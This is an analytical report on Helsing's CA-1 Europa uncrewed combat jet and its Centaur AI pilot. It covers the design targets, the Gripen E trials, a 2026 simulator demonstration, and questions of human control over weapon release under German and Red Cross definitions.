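# Helsing's CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed European combat aircraft

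## What is the CA-1 Europa, and what is it meant to do?

The CA-1 Europa is a jet-powered uncrewed combat aircraft under development at Helsing, a German defence company that specialises in artificial intelligence (AI). Helsing unveiled a full-size model on 25 September 2025 in Tussenhausen, Bavaria. The company intends its own AI pilot, Centaur, to fly the finished aircraft alone, in groups or beside crewed fighters. The CA-1 had not yet flown a year after the unveiling, and its first real test flight is due in 2027, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026).

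### Collaborative combat aircraft

Aircraft of this kind go by several overlapping names. An uncrewed combat aerial vehicle (UCAV) has no pilot on board and carries weapons or takes part directly in combat. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed combat aircraft designed to fly missions with crewed fighters. German sources often write UCCA, for uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft, and journalists often use the phrase "loyal wingman". The pairing is meant to let the crewed fighter stay back while the uncrewed aircraft carries extra sensors, missiles or jammers forward. Rugamer and Plucinska (2026), in *As Europe rearms, ‘wingman’ aircraft take center stage*, reported that European and US forces are rapidly developing such drones to complement their fighters.

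Much of the case for uncrewed combat aircraft is about cost. In its fact sheet for the unveiling, Helsing (2025) argued that the complexity of fighters has driven up costs and shrunk fleets, that pilots limit operations, and that sending them over defended territory is an unacceptable risk. Air forces therefore want more of what TWZ's *Helsing’s CA-1 Drone Is An MQ-28 Ghost Bat Lookalike* calls "combat mass", and they hope to get it from cheaper aircraft. These aircraft are usually called attritable, which means they are cheap enough that an air force can accept losing some in combat. It still hopes to get them back, unlike one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets.

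An uncrewed aircraft that costs less than a crewed fighter can reduce the cost of combat losses, but only if it does enough of the fighter's job. The average cost of losses per mission is the aircraft's price multiplied by the share of missions on which it is shot down. Airbus wants its own Wingman design to cost about a third as much as a modern crewed fighter, according to TWZ. At that price, an air force could lose aircraft three times as often for the same money, without losing pilots. But if the aircraft carried only a quarter of the fighter's weapons, it would need four missions to deliver the same load, and at equal loss rates the saving would be gone. Price and payload therefore matter greatly, and Helsing disclosed neither for the CA-1 at its unveiling.

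### Helsing and Grob Aircraft

Gundbert Scherf, Niklas Köhler and Torsten Reil founded Helsing in Munich in 2021, and the company first became known for its software. By June 2025 it was Europe's most valuable defence startup, according to Bloomberg's *Defense Startup Helsing Buys Grob Aircraft to Bring AI to Planes* (2025), having raised money in 2024 at a €5 billion valuation. It had also begun to sell hardware, including the HX-2 strike drone and an underwater glider, and its strike drones had been used in Ukraine.

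Helsing entered the wingman business as a supplier. When Airbus presented its Wingman model in June 2024, it named Helsing as its AI partner, and Janes reported that Helsing's work would include sensor-data fusion and electronic warfare algorithms. Fifteen months later, Helsing had its own competing design, the CA-1 Europa.

Helsing needed an aircraft maker to build the Europa. On 4 June 2025 it announced a binding agreement to buy Grob Aircraft, a Tussenhausen manufacturer of training aircraft with long experience in light composite structures (Helsing, 2025). Grob's aircraft had already served as the development platform for Cirra, Helsing's electronic warfare software, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), a law firm that advised the sellers. The firm also said the parties had agreed to keep the terms of the sale private. FlightGlobal reported that the purchase closed in July, and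 Reil said at the unveiling that joint work on the Europa had started before the purchase.

Helsing credits Grob with proven skill in designing and building aircraft of three to five tonnes. That is a fair reason to buy the company, but it is quite different from experience with armed, stealthy jets. TWZ also pointed out that Helsing is not known for making large, advanced uncrewed aircraft at scale.

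### The design study and its figures

The CA-1 that Helsing showed in September 2025 could not fly. Helsing (2025) called it a "full-size design study", and Jennings, in *Helsing reveals CA-1 Europa autonomous UCAV*, called it a full-scale conceptual mock-up. Helsing told FlightGlobal that it had conceived and built the CA-1 within a 14-week technology study. That is fast for a shape, an internal layout and a convincing model, but it does not show how long a flyable airframe would take. The published figures are design targets, because there was no aircraft on which to measure them.

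Helsing is aiming for a small jet with a length of 11 m, a wingspan of 10 m, a maximum take-off weight of 4 tonnes and a "high subsonic" top speed, meaning somewhat below the speed of sound. In most of its publicity, the company uses the broader label "three-to-five-ton class". The model has a single engine with an air inlet on each side of the fuselage, a kinked wing and two angled tail fins. Weapons go in an internal bay, which suits what Helsing calls a "low observable" design, because missiles hung under a wing reflect radar. FlightGlobal compared the weight with that of the first collaborative combat aircraft now in development for the US Air Force. TWZ found the whole design strikingly similar to the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone from Boeing's Australian subsidiary.

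Helsing also wants the aircraft to work from "improvised locations with minimal infrastructure", so that an enemy cannot ground a fleet by bombing a few air bases. The model had ordinary tricycle landing gear, so these locations will need a runway or a good stretch of road. Helsing has not published the length required.

Helsing also did not initially give a unit cost, engine type, range or payload weight, and Breaking Defense (2025) immediately noted that the first two were missing. Army Recognition's *Helsing unveils new CA1-EA electronic attack autonomous combat drone at ILA 2026* (2026) gave a payload figure in its coverage of the Berlin air show in June 2026, but Helsing's own release for the show (Helsing, 2026) still omitted all four.

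| | At the unveiling, September 2025 | By June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Helsing had chosen one but would not name it, according to FlightGlobal | Not named in Helsing's release |
| Range | No figure | No figure in Helsing's release |
| Payload | No figure | About 500 kg for the strike version, according to Army Recognition |
| Weapons | Internal bay, no list of weapons | No list in Helsing's release |
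| Unit price | "A fraction of a fighter jet", as Reil put it | No figure in Helsing's release |

The missing range is probably the most important of these. Of the 4-tonne take-off weight, 500 kg is payload, which leaves 3.5 tonnes for the empty aircraft and its fuel. Without an empty weight, outsiders cannot work out how much of that is fuel. The price description, "a fraction of a fighter jet", is also too vague to show how many aircraft an air force could afford to lose, since it could mean a half or a tenth.

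### The planned missions

Helsing's launch release explicitly named one mission, "deep precision strikes", meaning attacks on targets far behind the front. *Helsing Unveils CA-1 Europa Autonomous UCAV* (The Aviationist, 2025) adds reconnaissance, electronic warfare, the suppression of enemy air defences, and flying alongside crewed aircraft. The modular airframe is supposed to make these different missions possible, since ground crews would fit different sensors, jammers or weapons to the same aircraft. Reconnaissance looks like the least demanding mission, because it needs sensors and a way to send the data back. Deep strike also needs long range, and Helsing has not disclosed the aircraft's range.

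The CA-1 might fly a complete mission alone, share the work with others in a swarm, or accompany a crewed fighter, which would make it a CCA in the strict sense. Helsing's written release in September 2025 mentioned only the first two uses, but TWZ reported that the company also expected the CA-1 to work with crewed fighters, and TWZ judged that to be its main purpose. By June 2026, Helsing had made the third use explicit, naming the Eurofighter as an example of a jet that the new jamming version could protect.

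Germany has ordered the F-35A, an American stealth fighter, and TWZ suggested that Germany might want to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside them, as the US Air Force plans to do. But Helsing's releases do not mention the F-35, and a pairing would presumably require American cooperation on data links and software.

Helsing sells the CA-1 as an "autonomous fighter jet". A German trade report, *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026), describes it as a combat jet system for air-to-ground missions, but also quotes Helsing's claim that it is a completely new approach to securing control of the air. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because an air force can also win control of the air by destroying radars, missile batteries and airfields on the ground, though they suggest different kinds of aircraft to most readers.

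Helsing's more technical term, "multi-role jet" ("Mehrzweckjet" in the German release), falls between them. The company's later choices lean towards ground attack. In June 2026 it renamed the original aircraft CA-1KA, for Kinetic Attack (using weapons that do physical damage, as opposed to jamming), and called it the attack version. However, Centaur's published tests concern air combat, and Army Recognition's *CA-1 Europa Germany’s UCAV Brings Autonomous Collaborative Combat at Scale to Europe* (2025) listed compact air-to-air missiles among the bay's possible loads, while noting that Helsing had not detailed a certified set of weapons. On this evidence, the CA-1 is a strike aircraft first, with air combat as an ambition, and the word "fighter" suits the AI pilot's training more than anything yet published about the airframe.

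### The software on board and on the ground

Helsing presents the software as the real product and has named each part of it. Centaur, the pilot, is an AI agent for air combat that can steer an aircraft and recommend when to fire. Helsing trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good outcomes.

Cirra identifies and analyses enemy radars. A conventional warning system compares each radar signal it picks up with a library of known signatures. This works badly against modern air defences, whose radars can change their signals through software, so a familiar radar may no longer match anything in the library. Cirra uses deep learning (many-layered neural networks) to model how an emitter behaves. According to Airforce Technology, this lets it classify the emitter and infer the intent of air defence systems it has not encountered before. The algorithms run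 in real time on a dedicated onboard computer. After the flight, a separate Cirra ground station analyses the recordings and uses them to refine the libraries for later missions. Airforce Technology describes Cirra as assisting "the pilot", which suggests that Helsing developed it with crewed aircraft in mind. On the CA-1, its output would presumably go to Centaur and to the operators on the ground, though Helsing has not published how.

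Symphony coordinates the group. Helsing's product page, *CA-1 Europa Autonomous Uncrewed Combat Aerial Vehicle*, describes it as a platform for orchestrating capabilities across distributed assets. For example, one aircraft might detect a radar, a second relay its position and a third attack it, and software has to assign those jobs and share data among the aircraft.

In February 2026, Helsing (2026) announced a partnership with Hensoldt, a German sensor maker, which will supply radar, optical sensors, self-protection and electronic warfare equipment for the CA-1. Hensoldt will also provide a software suite called MDOcore as the "digital backbone" for data fusion, networking and mission coordination. This makes it harder to tell which software does what, because the product page listed coordination as a function of Symphony, which does not appear in the February release. MDOcore may carry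 the data that Symphony uses for planning, or one may have replaced part of the other.

Helsing promises a command-and-control system that would let operators on the ground plan missions and control and monitor the aircraft. It also advertises "fully autonomous operations" in places where an enemy jams communications. Such jamming may leave operators with little ability to control or monitor the aircraft. At the unveiling, TWZ found it unclear to what extent the CA-1 could fly missions without human interaction.

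### The electronic attack version

On 10 June 2026, at the ILA air show in Berlin, Helsing announced a second version, the CA-1EA. EA stands for Electronic Attack, which means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radars and communications. Helsing says the jammer would open safe corridors through air defences for the aircraft flying behind it, and promises this version for 2031, two years after the strike aircraft. Both would share an airframe, engine, autonomy software and ground control system, so an air force could buy jammers from the same production line and train the same operators for both.

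The CA-1EA differs from the strike version in its payload. According to Army Recognition, it has a second generator to power its jamming equipment and keeps about 250 kg of payload capacity, half that of the strike version. The jamming equipment thus takes up roughly the other 250 kg.

Army Recognition classes the work as escort jamming, in which the jammer flies with the attacking aircraft or ahead of them. In one arrangement it describes, CA-1EAs would fly up to 100 km in front of a group of Eurofighters. Stand-off jammers stay at a safer distance but need more power. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so with the same antenna, a jammer 20 km from a radar needs only a hundredth of the power of one 200 km away to have the same effect on the receiver. This lower power requirement makes a jammer on a 4-tonne aircraft plausible. Flying that close also puts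 the aircraft within reach of the missiles it is meant to counter, and its transmissions give away its position. An air force would hesitate to send a crew on such a flight, so the case for an attritable aircraft is strongest in this role.

While the CA-1EA jams a radar, the strike version, the CA-1KA, could destroy the radar or the missile launchers that depend on it. Army Recognition describes a formation whose aircraft covertly share radar data, so that most of them can navigate with cameras and avoid transmitting.

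Europe is short of escort jamming aircraft. Western escort jamming depends mainly on the American EA-18G Growler, and Germany has no comparable fleet. A jamming version of the Eurofighter, the Eurofighter EK, is on the way for Germany, and TWZ reports a requirement for an uncrewed aircraft to accompany it. Whether the CA-1EA could fill that role depends on how much jamming 250 kg of equipment and one extra generator can produce, and over which radar frequencies. Helsing's June release specifies neither.

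## How does the Centaur AI pilot work, and what have its tests shown?

Centaur is older than the CA-1. Helsing began developing it in 2023, according to *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025). The company publicly confirmed the project on 3 June 2024 (Helsing, 2024), more than a year before it showed the aircraft. At that time, it intended Centaur for other manufacturers' aircraft: fighters already in service, loyal wingmen, and the multinational fighter programmes FCAS and GCAP.

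Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, flew Centaur in a Gripen E in May 2025. Saab holds 5 per cent of Helsing after investing €75 million under a 2023 agreement, as Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* noted. Nearly all the public evidence about how well Centaur fights comes from the Gripen flights and a simulator demonstration in September 2026, and the accounts of both come mainly from companies that hope to sell the technology.

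### How self-play produces an air combat agent

Centaur relies on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values. According to Felstead, it takes in the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from command and control. It then steers the aircraft, engages targets and coordinates with other aircraft over data links.

In reinforcement learning, programmers do not write the tactics that connect inputs to outputs. They build a simulator and a scoring rule, called the reward, and the agent learns by fighting:

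1. The simulator sets up a fight and gives the agent the information that its sensors would provide.
2. The agent responds with a control command. The simulator moves all the aircraft forward by a fraction of a second, and the exchange repeats until the fight ends.
3. The reward adds points for good outcomes, such as destroying the opponent, and subtracts them for bad ones, such as crashing.
4. After many fights, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that choices with better results than expected become more likely.

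The agent learns to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is usually a number slightly below 1. A late win counts for a little less than an early one, but because it still counts, training can credit a turn made a minute before the missile hit.

In self-play, the agent trains against a copy or an earlier version of itself. Both sides start out as poor pilots, so each can win sometimes, and the opponent improves as the agent does. The copies may become very good at beating each other but remain weak against anyone who fights differently. Developers can reduce this risk by adding opponents with other styles.

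*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) gives the kind of detail that Helsing does not publish. The simulated jets fight at close range with cannon and carry no missiles, so their tactics differ from Centaur's, but the training follows the same general loop. The agent receives its position, speed and acceleration, along with its distance and angles to the nearest opponent. It controls the ailerons, elevator, rudder, throttle and trigger. Its opponents get harder in stages. They first fly between random points, then chase the agent, then fight as copies of it, and finally switch at random among several learned styles.

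The reward strongly affects how boldly such an agent fights. In the Swiss study, the agent that learns to attack earns between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with the full 10 for a kill from directly behind, and loses 5 for crashing or losing the duel. If it must choose between staying out of a fight, for 0 points, and entering one that ends in either a kill from behind or its own loss, entering has an expected score of 10p − 5(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning. That score is positive whenever p is above one in three. If a kill earned only 5 points, the threshold would be one in two. An air force would presumably want a cautious reward for a crewed Gripen and a bolder one for an attritable CA-1, but Helsing has not published the reward for either aircraft.

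These agents also need many fights because their training algorithm changes their behaviour in small steps. Selmonaj and colleagues use an algorithm that maximises rA − |A|(r − 1)²/(2ε), averaged over the recorded choices. Here A is how much better a choice turned out than expected (negative if worse), r is its new probability divided by its old one, and ε is a small constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives r = 1 + ε for a choice that turned out well and r = 1 − ε for one that turned out badly. With ε at 0.2, for example, a manoeuvre with a probability of 10 per cent would move to about 12 per cent. Small steps stop one lucky fight from overturning what the agent has learned, but they also slow learning, so developers run many simulations in parallel.

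### What Helsing has disclosed

Helsing (2025) has confirmed that Centaur learns by self-play in a training system it calls the RL-Factory. In 2024 the company also mentioned an "end-to-end approach", which usually means that one learned system handles everything from input to action, without separate hand-written stages. That year it also mentioned foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt. Helsing has not explained what these models contribute, and it did not mention them in its 2025 announcement.

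Helsing has not disclosed the reward used to train Centaur, the size or structure of its network, the accuracy of the simulator, or Centaur's win rates. The company's product page, *Autonomous air dominance*, claims "human-level performance in air combat" but gives no score, opponent or rules. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the reward could look for ways to exploit it. But outsiders cannot check the claim, and "human-level" could mean that Centaur matches an average pilot in one type of duel or an expert in many.

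### Decades of experience in a day

Helsing claims that Centaur acquires "decades of virtual air combat experience in as little as 24 hours". Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, estimated that the agent that flew in the Gripen had accumulated about 50 "pilot years" in a few hours.

How impressive this is depends on what "a year" means. A calendar year has about 8,766 hours, but a fighter pilot spends only a small part of it in the air. For illustration, the table below is based on 200 flight hours per pilot per year, five hours for "a few hours", and each simulation running in real time.

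| | Simulated flying needed | Simulations running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 calendar years in 24 hours | 263,000 hours | about 11,000 |
| 30 pilot-years in 24 hours | 6,000 hours | 250 |
| 50 calendar years in 5 hours | 438,000 hours | about 88,000 |
| 50 pilot-years in 5 hours | 10,000 hours | 2,000 |

Bordes's wording suggests pilot-years, the easier reading. If the simulator runs ten times faster than real time, the numbers in the last column fall by a factor of ten. Either way, the claim is believable for a company with a large computing budget.

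It is also no longer unusual. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reported that a new Swedish computing centre lets Saab run a one-hour test flight a billion times in the time older processors took to run it 1,200 times. AIN did not say how long that was, but 1,200 hours is six pilot-years at the 200 hours a year assumed above, and a billion hours is about 114,000 calendar years.

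The comparison with human experience is also weak because simulated and real hours teach different things. A simulated hour can consist entirely of combat, while a pilot's hour includes the flight to the training area and back, so the simulated hour may teach more tactics. But every simulation can contain the same mistake. If the simulator gives an enemy missile a range of 80 km and the real one reaches 100 km, the agent will learn that 90 km is safe, and another thousand years of simulated training will only reinforce the error. Flights in a real aircraft can expose some of these mistakes.

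### The Gripen E flights

The Gripen trials were part of Project Beyond, which Saab and Helsing first presented in November 2024, according to Jennings in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*. The Swedish Defence Materiel Administration paid for the entire project. Peter Nilsson, who heads Saab's advanced programmes, said the main work began in April 2025 and the aircraft took off with Centaur eight weeks later. Helsing says the effort took just under six months from conception to flight.

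Saab (2025) announced three flights over the Baltic Sea, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. The pilot switched Centaur on, and it flew the aircraft through beyond-visual-range (BVR) fights, in which opponents find each other by sensors and use long-range missiles. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Centaur signalled to the pilot when to fire the simulated weapons.

On the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D and tracked it using data from the Gripen E's own sensors. According to the English version of the announcement in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles from which the aircraft approached each other. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that an airborne early warning system supported both Gripens with targeting data and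 command functions. In some fights the team cut off the command data to see how Centaur would perform without it.

Reports disagree about the first two flights. Felstead dated all three flights to 28 May and described the Gripen D as the opponent without distinguishing between flights. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) reported that the first two took place "via a simulator", and that on the third a pilot followed the AI's commands. The companies' statements contradict parts of both accounts. Saab counted all three as flights in the Gripen E and dated the third to 3 June, and both companies said that Centaur controlled the aircraft. Saab mentioned the "real" Gripen D only in connection with the third flight. Helsing wrote that a second crewed Gripen flew as the opponent, but did not say on which flights. The best reading is that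 all three flights were real but only the last certainly had a real opponent. The first two may have used virtual opponents, which would explain Shephard's mention of a simulator.

These flights are the strongest evidence for Centaur. They show that an agent that began in simulation could read real sensor data, steer a supersonic fighter and keep working when it lost some of its information. They do not show how well it fought, because the companies did not publish the number of engagements, who won them, or how often the safety pilot took over. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said "it is not a given" that a human would beat an AI-supported opponent. He has flown with Centaur, but he also works for the company that sells the Gripen.

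The United States had already flown an AI-controlled fighter against a crewed one in September 2023, when the X-62A VISTA, an experimental jet based on the two-seat F-16D, fought a mock dogfight against an F-16. The X-62A carried a pilot as a failsafe. A dogfight takes place at close range and demands fast, precise flying, while a beyond-visual-range (BVR) fight leaves more time for each manoeuvre but depends on incomplete sensor information and on judging when to shoot and when to turn away. The two programmes therefore tested different skills, and the results of one can't substitute for those of the other.

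Saab stresses that its aircraft, unlike the X-62A, was a standard Gripen E. Johan Segertoft, who runs the Gripen business, told reporters that it was "not a test aircraft", although Jennings called it a testbed and AIN a trials aircraft. Both descriptions can be true if Saab reserves the aircraft for trials but equips it with the standard software. More importantly, the Gripen keeps its mission software separate from its flight controls, so engineers can add an agent like Centaur without rewriting the software that keeps the aircraft flying.

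### Later flights and a rival from Saab

Saab planned more flights with Centaur for the rest of 2025. Nilsson also spoke of two AI-enabled Gripens fighting two crewed opponents, though TWZ reported that this would happen in simulation. Later coverage includes no results from either. A German agency report in September 2026 mentioned, without dates or details, that Centaur was also being tested in real combat aircraft. In November 2026, AIN wrote that Saab and Helsing were still developing Centaur, but it gave a date for only one Centaur flight, 28 May 2025.

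By then Saab had revealed its own AI agents. AIN reported that Saab had been testing them aboard the Gripen E for around two years, which would put the earliest of those flights before Centaur's. Kolibowski (2026), in *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*, reported from Saab's press materials that one agent controlled the aircraft in beyond-visual-range (BVR) scenarios. Nilsson said that Saab's agents were ready for operational use and that the remaining delay was due to the Swedish customer's ability to absorb them.

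A second group of engineers got a similar agent to work in the same fighter, which makes Centaur's achievement more credible but less distinctive. Saab, Helsing's closest partner on the Gripen, can now offer a competing AI pilot and says it wants to fly other developers' agents alongside its own.

### The simulator demonstration of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, German media reported that Centaur had beaten human pilots in a simulator in Munich, in front of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. The fullest account is *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, which misprints the minister's name as Freiberger. *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten*, from the agency dpa, gives the correct name.

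Centaur's opponents were a former German military pilot with long experience as a test pilot and a former Mexican air force pilot. They lost "several times". The report does not give the rules, how many fights there were, how many the humans won, or which aircraft and weapons were simulated. It is also unclear whether the pilots had time to get used to the simulator, and whether Centaur received only the information they could see.

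Winning every fight in a short series would be weak evidence of a high win rate. For example, a hypothetical agent that wins only 55 per cent of its fights in the long run would still win all five fights in a five-fight series about one time in twenty. The demonstration makes it plausible that Centaur can beat experienced pilots under conditions that Helsing chose, but it does not establish a win rate.

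Helsing's training simulation used to depend on real military recordings of the ground, enemy aircraft, weather and wind, according to Robert Fink, the company's chief technology officer. Users now enter the conditions they want, such as terrain, time of day and visibility, and what Fink calls "synthetic AI" generates a matching environment. He said this shortens decades of training to minutes or hours.

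Generated environments let Helsing produce rare situations whenever it needs them, and an agent that has trained in thousands of different settings is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. The generator can easily vary the weather around an enemy fighter, but it cannot supply facts that Helsing does not have. For example, the true range of that fighter's radar has to come from intelligence services. Helsing has not published any comparison between its generated environments and real flights.

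### What carries over to the CA-1

Helsing can reuse its training system on the CA-1, along with its experience of connecting Centaur to a real fighter's sensors and controls. But the trained agent will need more work, because the Gripen E is supersonic and the CA-1 is designed to be subsonic. A missile fired from a slower aircraft starts with less energy and so has a shorter range, and a slower aircraft needs more time to escape an incoming missile. The distances at which Centaur learned to fire and retreat in the Gripen would therefore be wrong for the CA-1.

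Teaching Centaur the new distances should be quick if Helsing's claims about training speed are right, but getting an accurate simulator will be harder. For the Gripen trials, Helsing first trained Centaur with simulation data from an aircraft whose production version had been flying since 2019. The CA-1 has not flown, so any simulation of it rests on calculations and ground tests until Helsing can check it against flight measurements.

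The sensors will change too. Hensoldt's equipment for the CA-1 includes a new missile warning system, CAIRAS, which will enter series production on the aircraft, according to *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1*. An agent that has learned how much to rely on a Gripen's sensors must relearn this for equipment with different ranges and errors. The trials with missing command data are encouraging because the CA-1 may have to operate under jamming, but deliberately cutting one data source is a much milder test than an enemy feeding false signals into several.

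The published Gripen tests cover air combat, with a pilot in the cockpit throughout the flight. The CA-1 will have nobody aboard to take over, so its software must also handle take-off, landing and failures. Conventional autopilots can do much of this, so Centaur need not learn all of it. But a safety pilot also notices when an agent does something strange and stops it before the aircraft is lost. How often pilots intervened in this way on the Gripen would be one of the most useful figures Saab and Helsing could publish.

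The test evidence applies less to ground attack, the main job of the CA-1's strike version. Nilsson named attacks on ground targets and air defences as later steps for AI in the Gripen, after air combat. Self-play is also less suited to these missions. In a duel between fighters, a copy of the agent can serve as the opponent, but an air defence battery has different equipment and aims, so Helsing would have to train a second agent to run it or write its behaviour by hand. The reward is also harder to write because it has to account for civilians and friendly forces near the target.

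Helsing also wants several CA-1s to fight together, but the published Gripen tests put one AI-controlled aircraft against one opponent. Selmonaj and colleagues trained their flying agents one against one, because information about additional aircraft could disturb precise control. They then trained a higher-level commander agent to choose when each aircraft should attack, seek a better position or defend itself in three-against-three fights. This layered design improved combat performance in their simulations. Helsing has not published a comparable result for a group of aircraft under Centaur's control, in simulation or in the air.

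## Who would decide when the aircraft uses force?

In the Gripen tests, Centaur signalled when to fire and the pilot decided whether to do so. TWZ quoted Johan Segertoft of Saab as saying that the pilot would remain the aircraft's commander. Because the CA-1 has no pilot, the signal could instead go by radio to an operator on the ground or to the pilot of an accompanying fighter, or it could trigger the weapon directly. Direct triggering needs little new technology, because a program that can signal a pilot to fire can also send the command to the weapon. Helsing and its customers therefore have to choose whether to keep a person between the signal and the weapon, and the Gripen flights don't indicate what they will choose.

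### Four decisions behind the word "autonomous"

On a combat aircraft, "autonomous" can refer to any of four decisions: how to fly, which route or tactic to use, which target to attack, and when to release a weapon. Airline pilots have long left much of the flying to an autopilot without controversy. The dispute over autonomous weapons is mainly about selecting targets and releasing weapons. Helsing's launch release and product page for the CA-1 are least specific about these two decisions.

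| Decision | What Helsing has stated about the CA-1 | Who decides, on that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft | Centaur can control it "natively" | Software |
| Route and tactics | Operators plan and control missions; onboard AI handles "mission execution" | Both, with no published boundary |
| Selecting a target | Onboard AI provides "situational awareness"; nothing on who picks the target | Unknown |
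| Releasing a weapon | The aircraft will "deliver precise effects"; nothing on who approves them | Unknown |

The "fully autonomous operations" that Helsing advertises for jammed areas are also in tension with the operators' command system described in its launch release, because operators cannot control an aircraft they cannot communicate with.

Helsing's promises, as worded, could all be true of three very different weapons. In the first, operators make the important decisions while the link still works. In the second, "fully autonomous" refers only to flying and navigation. In the third, the aircraft finds and attacks targets by itself once it loses contact.

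Lost contact would not be rare for an aircraft that Helsing wants to send deep into defended territory. Even without jamming, a stealthy aircraft may avoid transmitting. An operator might then be able to send an order to abort but would not see what the aircraft's sensors had found.

### A jammed link and a moving target

Suppose an operator approves a strike on a mobile missile launcher while the CA-1 is still 300 km away. At 900 km/h, a plausible speed for this aircraft, the flight takes 20 minutes. The launcher drives off at 40 km/h just after the approval, and five minutes later the enemy jams the radio link. When the aircraft arrives, the launcher could be up to 13 km from its old position, anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres. The aircraft's next action depends on the rule that Helsing or the air force has built into the software.

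Under prior approval, the operator's decision remains valid after the link fails. If the operator approved a set of coordinates and the launcher has since moved, the aircraft attacks empty ground or whatever is there now. A person made the decision, but before the situation changed. The law of armed conflict also requires an attacker to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Nobody can do that if neither the operator nor the software checks the target. Under a stricter version of prior approval, the aircraft would fire only if its sensors found the launcher at the approved spot. The software could then call off an attack but could not choose a new one.

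A return-home rule would make the aircraft turn back when it loses the link. This preserves the most human control, because the aircraft cannot release a weapon without a working connection to a person. But it also gives the enemy an easy defence, since a jammer could turn back a whole formation without shooting anything down. An air force could soften the rule by letting the aircraft wait a few minutes or climb to regain contact, but this would use fuel and increase its exposure to missiles.

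With onboard target selection, the aircraft would search for the launcher and attack it. The operator would have approved a type of target, and the software would decide which object belongs to that type. Even an accurate classifier can pick the wrong object. Suppose the search area contains 200 other large trucks, and the software recognises 95 per cent of launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of other trucks for launchers. Searching the whole area would produce about two false matches and at most one correct match, so roughly two out of three matches would be wrong.

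Limiting the search to within 2 km of the original position would reduce the expected number of false matches to about 0.05, because it would cover only four or five of the trucks if they are evenly spread. But the launcher would probably have left that area. A transmitting air defence radar would be easier to identify, since ordinary trucks don't emit radar signals and Helsing built Cirra to classify such signals, though the radar's crew can switch it off.

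### Helsing's statements on human control

Helsing's general statements on human control do not establish which of these rules the CA-1 would follow. In an ethics statement that predates the aircraft, Helsing particularly emphasized choosing which democracies to work with. It also described the "human-in-loop", a person whose approval the system needs before it acts, as a "well established" topic. This description acknowledges the debate but does not commit Helsing to having a person approve each strike.

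Digital Watch's *Pre 10* summarised a 2025 discussion in which Benjamin Tallis of Helsing argued that autonomous weapons extend existing principles of military command, because commanders already delegate limited tasks to people and can delegate them to machines in a similar way. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE warned against treating AI as a simple tool, arguing that it reorganises how decisions are made and raises hard questions about the commander's intent and the system's reliability. The launcher example supports both views. The operator delegated a limited task, but a human pilot who found a row of similar trucks could ask what the commander wanted, while the software would apply whatever matching rule it had.

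In November 2026, Helsing introduced Clarity, a battlefield intelligence platform. EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026) reported that it organises information for operators to review. This suggests that Helsing sees a place for human review, but Clarity is a different product from the CA-1, and people who review targets before a mission may have no contact with the aircraft by the end of the mission.

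*KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* reports that Helsing's managers also said, at the simulator demonstration in September 2026, that the company's AI could not damage outside computer systems because it could not break out of its limited military environment. Robert Fink, the chief technology officer, contrasted Helsing's synthetic training AI with the models of American start-ups and said that Helsing does not give this AI all the capabilities of a computer.

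The assurance is plausible for a program that produces only simulated landscapes or steering commands, although Helsing offered no technical evidence for it. It concerns computer security, and Fink was describing the training AI, not the software that would fly the aircraft. It does not rule out targeting errors, because a CA-1 could attack the wrong truck while operating entirely within its military environment.

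### German rules

A German buyer would have to follow BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an AI policy that the defence ministry put into force on 9 April 2026. Germany supports international efforts to regulate or outlaw lethal autonomous weapons, but the ministry defines them narrowly. The definition covers only systems whose main purpose is to use lethal force solely against people, and which perceive, assess, decide, act and learn without any human influence or control. The CA-1 would probably fall outside this definition because its intended targets include radars and missile launchers. If a human assigned the mission, that would be a second reason to exclude it.

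The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons much more broadly, as weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Ethik und Militär's *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act*. A CA-1 with onboard target selection would meet that definition, so Germany could buy an aircraft that the Red Cross considers an autonomous weapon while still opposing autonomous weapons as its own ministry defines them.

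The ministry also distinguishes human control from human interaction. It wants people to take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but does not require this for every use of a weapon. It says less interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. That reasoning would fit Centaur's duels with other fighters. It applies less well to the air-to-ground missions that *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* gives as the aircraft's purpose, unless the target is remote.

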